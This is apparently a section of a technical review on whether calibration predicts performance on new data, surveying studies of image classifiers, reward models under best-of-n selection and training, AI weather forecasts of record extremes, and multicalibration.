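### Classifiers that match until the images change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers by several methods and tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. The methods had similarly low calibration error when the distortion was slight. Their errors differed more as it grew stronger, and *ensembles*, which average the predictions of several independently trained networks, did best. A network recalibrated on ordinary pictures was well calibrated on other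 ordinary pictures, but its calibration error rose sharply on distorted ones. In a smaller test with handwritten digits, the method with the worst accuracy on ordinary digits had the best Brier score on heavily altered ones.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one network by the same method on the same pictures, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process *underspecified*, meaning that many different networks fit the training task equally well and nothing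 in the task selects the ones that will do well on new cases.

They also compared calibration curves, using ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies had nearly identical curves on each of the four camera types seen in training, but clearly different curves on a fifth type that was not in training. The curves for the fifth type are rough because they come from only 287 images, but AUC also varied more among the ten copies on that camera than on the standard test set (p = 0.007).

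### Translated and scrambled text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model that chooses the better of two summaries. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German. They measured calibration error as the gap between the model's confidence in its choice and how often that choice matched the rater's.

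| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error. Mean confidence would then be about 87% for English text and 86% for translated summaries, so it hardly changed while accuracy fell by almost seven points. Translating only the prompts would have lowered confidence to 81%, which would explain why calibration improved even though accuracy got slightly worse.

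LeVine and colleagues then scrambled the text by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. Light scrambling of the summaries made calibration worse, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell far enough that calibration became better than on the original text. Like DeGroot's useless forecaster, a model that can't tell two summaries apart and reports about 50% is well calibrated. Measuring resolution would have shown that the model had become worse at telling summaries apart, but LeVine and colleagues report only accuracy and calibration error. They add that the original preferences may no longer apply once both summaries are close to nonsense.

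More recent studies tested whether a correction fitted on familiar cases carries over to new ones. Park and colleagues found that standard recalibration methods for process reward models did poorly on competition problems that differed from the familiar ones. The reward model from the Qwen family started out badly calibrated but was better calibrated than the other two after fine-tuning, so its initial miscalibration was a poor guide to how well a developer could correct it.

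Landesberg and Narayan fitted their correction for a cheap judge on one chatbot's answers. The correction also worked for a near-copy of that chatbot, a premium model and a version with a different prompt, but it failed for a deliberately unhelpful system. Their check for bias needs labels from each new system, so it can detect a failure but not predict one.

### Reward models under optimisation

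Best-of-n selection and training also expose a reward model to new cases. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size, made by pretraining five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

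The reward models' ratings diverged when Eisenstein and colleagues used the models to pick answers. A reward model can be expected to overrate the answers it picks, because answers it scores too high are more likely to be picked. Comparing the other reward models' ratings is therefore more informative. Models from the same pretraining run also rated the chosen answers highly, while those from different runs rated them significantly lower. Models that share pretraining evidently share some errors.

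For both summaries and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. This alone is weak evidence of a shift, because two imperfect reward models will often disagree about the best of 16 similar answers even on familiar material. The training results are stronger evidence, because the reward models' rankings of a language model's answers grew less alike as the language model was trained against one of them, especially when the penalty for moving away from its original behaviour was small.

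Averaging several reward models, like averaging repeated runs of one system, reduces only the errors they don't share. In line with this, ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Neither kind of ensemble removed the shared errors. Language models trained for factual summaries made them too short, and those trained for summary quality made them too long. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal guarantee for averaging unbiased reward models and explains why shared errors remain after averaging.

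Eisenstein and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration or resolution, so it is unknown whether measuring those too would have told the models apart in advance. Only a case-by-case comparison could show how much of a model's error the others share.

### Record-breaking weather

The way an evaluator picks the new cases can reverse a ranking. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI weather models with HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF. They used forecasts from 708 start times in 2022, up to ten days ahead, and looked at temperatures and winds that broke the local record for the month. Here are the results for heat records:

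| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the times and places where a record was broken, HRES generally came first. That method ignores false alarms, which are HRES's main weakness. With a score that counts them, HRES did considerably worse than the AI models at longer ranges. But this score is also skewed, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome lie equally far from the record on opposite sides.

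Overall accuracy only partly predicted how well the models forecast records. Beyond the first day, Aurora gave the best temperature forecasts overall, and it generally did best on records under the score that counts false alarms. Pangu-Weather was generally the worst model overall, but under that score it often beat HRES and GraphCast on records at longer ranges.

Biegert and colleagues also split this score into components. Resolution was similar for all four models, though lowest for Pangu-Weather. Miscalibration accounted for most of the differences in score and rose steeply for HRES at longer forecast ranges. The models' forecasts therefore contained roughly the same information about extremes but differed in how often they predicted them. The models forecast temperature and wind speed rather than probabilities, and Biegert and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the components.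 HRES also simulates one possible future, whereas the decomposition treats every forecast as an average of possible futures.

Biegert and colleagues warn that the components are not meaningful when an evaluator scores only the cases where a record fell. The same problem arises with yes-or-no events. Systems A and B both score 0.21 on the 50 cases in which the event happened. A system that always reports 0.9 would score 0.01 on those cases but 0.41 on all 100. An overseer tested only on harmful outputs could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

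### Calibrated in every population at once

A stronger test is whether a system is calibrated in each of several populations. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of a classifier that predicts a 90% chance of illness. If 85% of the patients given this prediction are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may depend on something that differs between hospitals, such as marks that technicians leave on X-rays. With equal numbers of these patients from each hospital, the pooled frequency is 90%, so a test on the pooled data would miss the difference.

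Pooling can completely hide the difference between two tied systems. Suppose half of all objects belong to the target class, and each system reports 0.75 or 0.25. One relies on shape, which indicates the right class 75% of the time in every population. The other relies on colour, which is right 80% of the time in population 1, 70% in population 2 and 10% in a new population.

| System | Pooled Brier score | Pooled miscalibration | Miscalibration in population 1 | Miscalibration in population 2 | Brier score in new population |
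|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Colour | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.5125 |

All of Murphy's and Yates's terms match when an evaluator pools populations 1 and 2. Measuring each population separately shows that the colour system's reports are too cautious in population 1 and too extreme in population 2. The difference between 80% and 70% is small enough that an evaluator would need about 290 cases from each population to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

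Wald and colleagues prove that calibration in enough populations can rule out dependence on such clues, under these conditions:

- The base rate is the same in every population.
- Among cases with the same outcome, the clues follow a normal distribution.
- Some clues keep that distribution everywhere, while d *spurious* clues change theirs from one population to the next.
- The classifier bases its report on a weighted sum of the clues.
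- It is perfectly calibrated in more than 2d populations, which do not line up in a special, coincidental way.

The classifier must then give every spurious clue a weight of zero, and it stays calibrated in all other populations of this kind. With ten spurious clues, the theorem requires at least 21 populations. A second theorem, also for weighted sums, covers numerical predictions from causes whose distribution shifts. Both theorems assume unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues treat them more as motivation than as full justification. The test also needs an accuracy check, because a system that always reports the base rate would pass it.

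One test of the idea used satellite images from unseen regions. Accuracy in the worst region was 32.6% for an ordinary classifier and 33.1% after recalibration on pooled data. Choosing the recalibration that did best in its worst training population raised accuracy to 37.2%, and fine-tuning the classifier to be calibrated in every training population raised it to 44.2%. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, both kinds of recalibration raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning raised it to 75.8%, but repeated runs varied so much that these gains are uncertain.

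### Populations without labels

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, start from one labelled population and prepare for others that the analyst hasn't seen. They assume covariate shift. Write w(x) for how much more common input x is in the new population. Then

new mean outcome − new mean report = average over old cases of w(x)(o − r)

*Multicalibration* adjusts a system until the average of c(x)(o − r) is close to zero for every weighting c on a chosen list. If w is on the list, the mean report in the new population must be close to the true base rate. If w isn't on the list, the error is at most slightly larger than that of the best correction that uses a weighting from the list. The usual correction, by contrast, requires fitting a new weighting for each population.

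The mixed system, which ignores its second clue, shows what the list has to contain. It has no bias overall. Now suppose the second clue becomes favourable in three-quarters of cases instead of half. Favourable cases get a weight of 1.5 and unfavourable ones 0.5, and the weighted average of o − r is

0.5 × 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The mixed system's mean report will be 0.1 too low. An analyst who had listed the second clue would have found and corrected the error in advance, but one who had listed only the first would not.

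The guarantee covers only bias, not resolution, the Brier score or the whole calibration curve. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that a covariate shift leaves that curve unchanged exactly when the average true chance among the cases given each report stays the same. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from estimating averages to making predictions and measuring their uncertainty, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration carries over to the new population.

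Multicalibration would not protect the colour system, because the relation between colour and class changes. Wald's test can detect that kind of change, but it needs labels from several populations in which that relation already differs. A pooled component profile provides neither the protection of multicalibration nor a way to detect such a change.

### Calibration as a predictor

A few studies test directly whether calibration predicts accuracy on new data. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models to classify coloured digits and measured each model's average calibration error across the training populations. This error had a strong correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in a new population. However, the link between colour and digit was reversed in the new population, so the test suited a measure that detects reliance on colour.

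The relation is less dependable elsewhere. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that lower calibration error went with better accuracy on new data in some tasks and worse accuracy in others. The same was true of calibration measured across several populations. Ordinary classification error was always the strongest predictor of accuracy on new data.

That agrees with *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which found that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on new data across many kinds of model and shift, with some exceptions. D'Amour and colleagues' results don't really conflict with this, because Miller's models differed widely in accuracy, whereas D'Amour's copies were practically tied. Accuracy on familiar data was therefore little help in predicting how the copies would differ on new data, and another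 measure is needed when scores are tied.

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) comes closer to that situation. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks in a large collection, calibration error correlated strongly with accuracy on corrupted images. For most measures, the correlation disappeared when the researchers widened the group to the top 4,000. In the smaller group, calibration error also correlated with accuracy on ordinary images, so it may not have added any information beyond that accuracy.

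Some useful predictors of performance need data from the new cases. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error and classification error rose together as images changed, with a steady relation within some families of networks. A network's new calibration error can therefore be estimated from its new classification error. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluated a method that predicts accuracy from how often models agree with each other on new inputs, without needing the outcomes. The method's predictions had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.926 on artistic renditions of objects and 0.979 on the RxRx1 images, although calibration was much worse on RxRx1.

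No known study has measured the full component profiles of AI forecasters, reward models or overseers with tied scores and tested whether the differences predicted which systems would fail on new cases. Existing tests mostly measure calibration error in image classifiers, and leave out resolution, slope and scatter.
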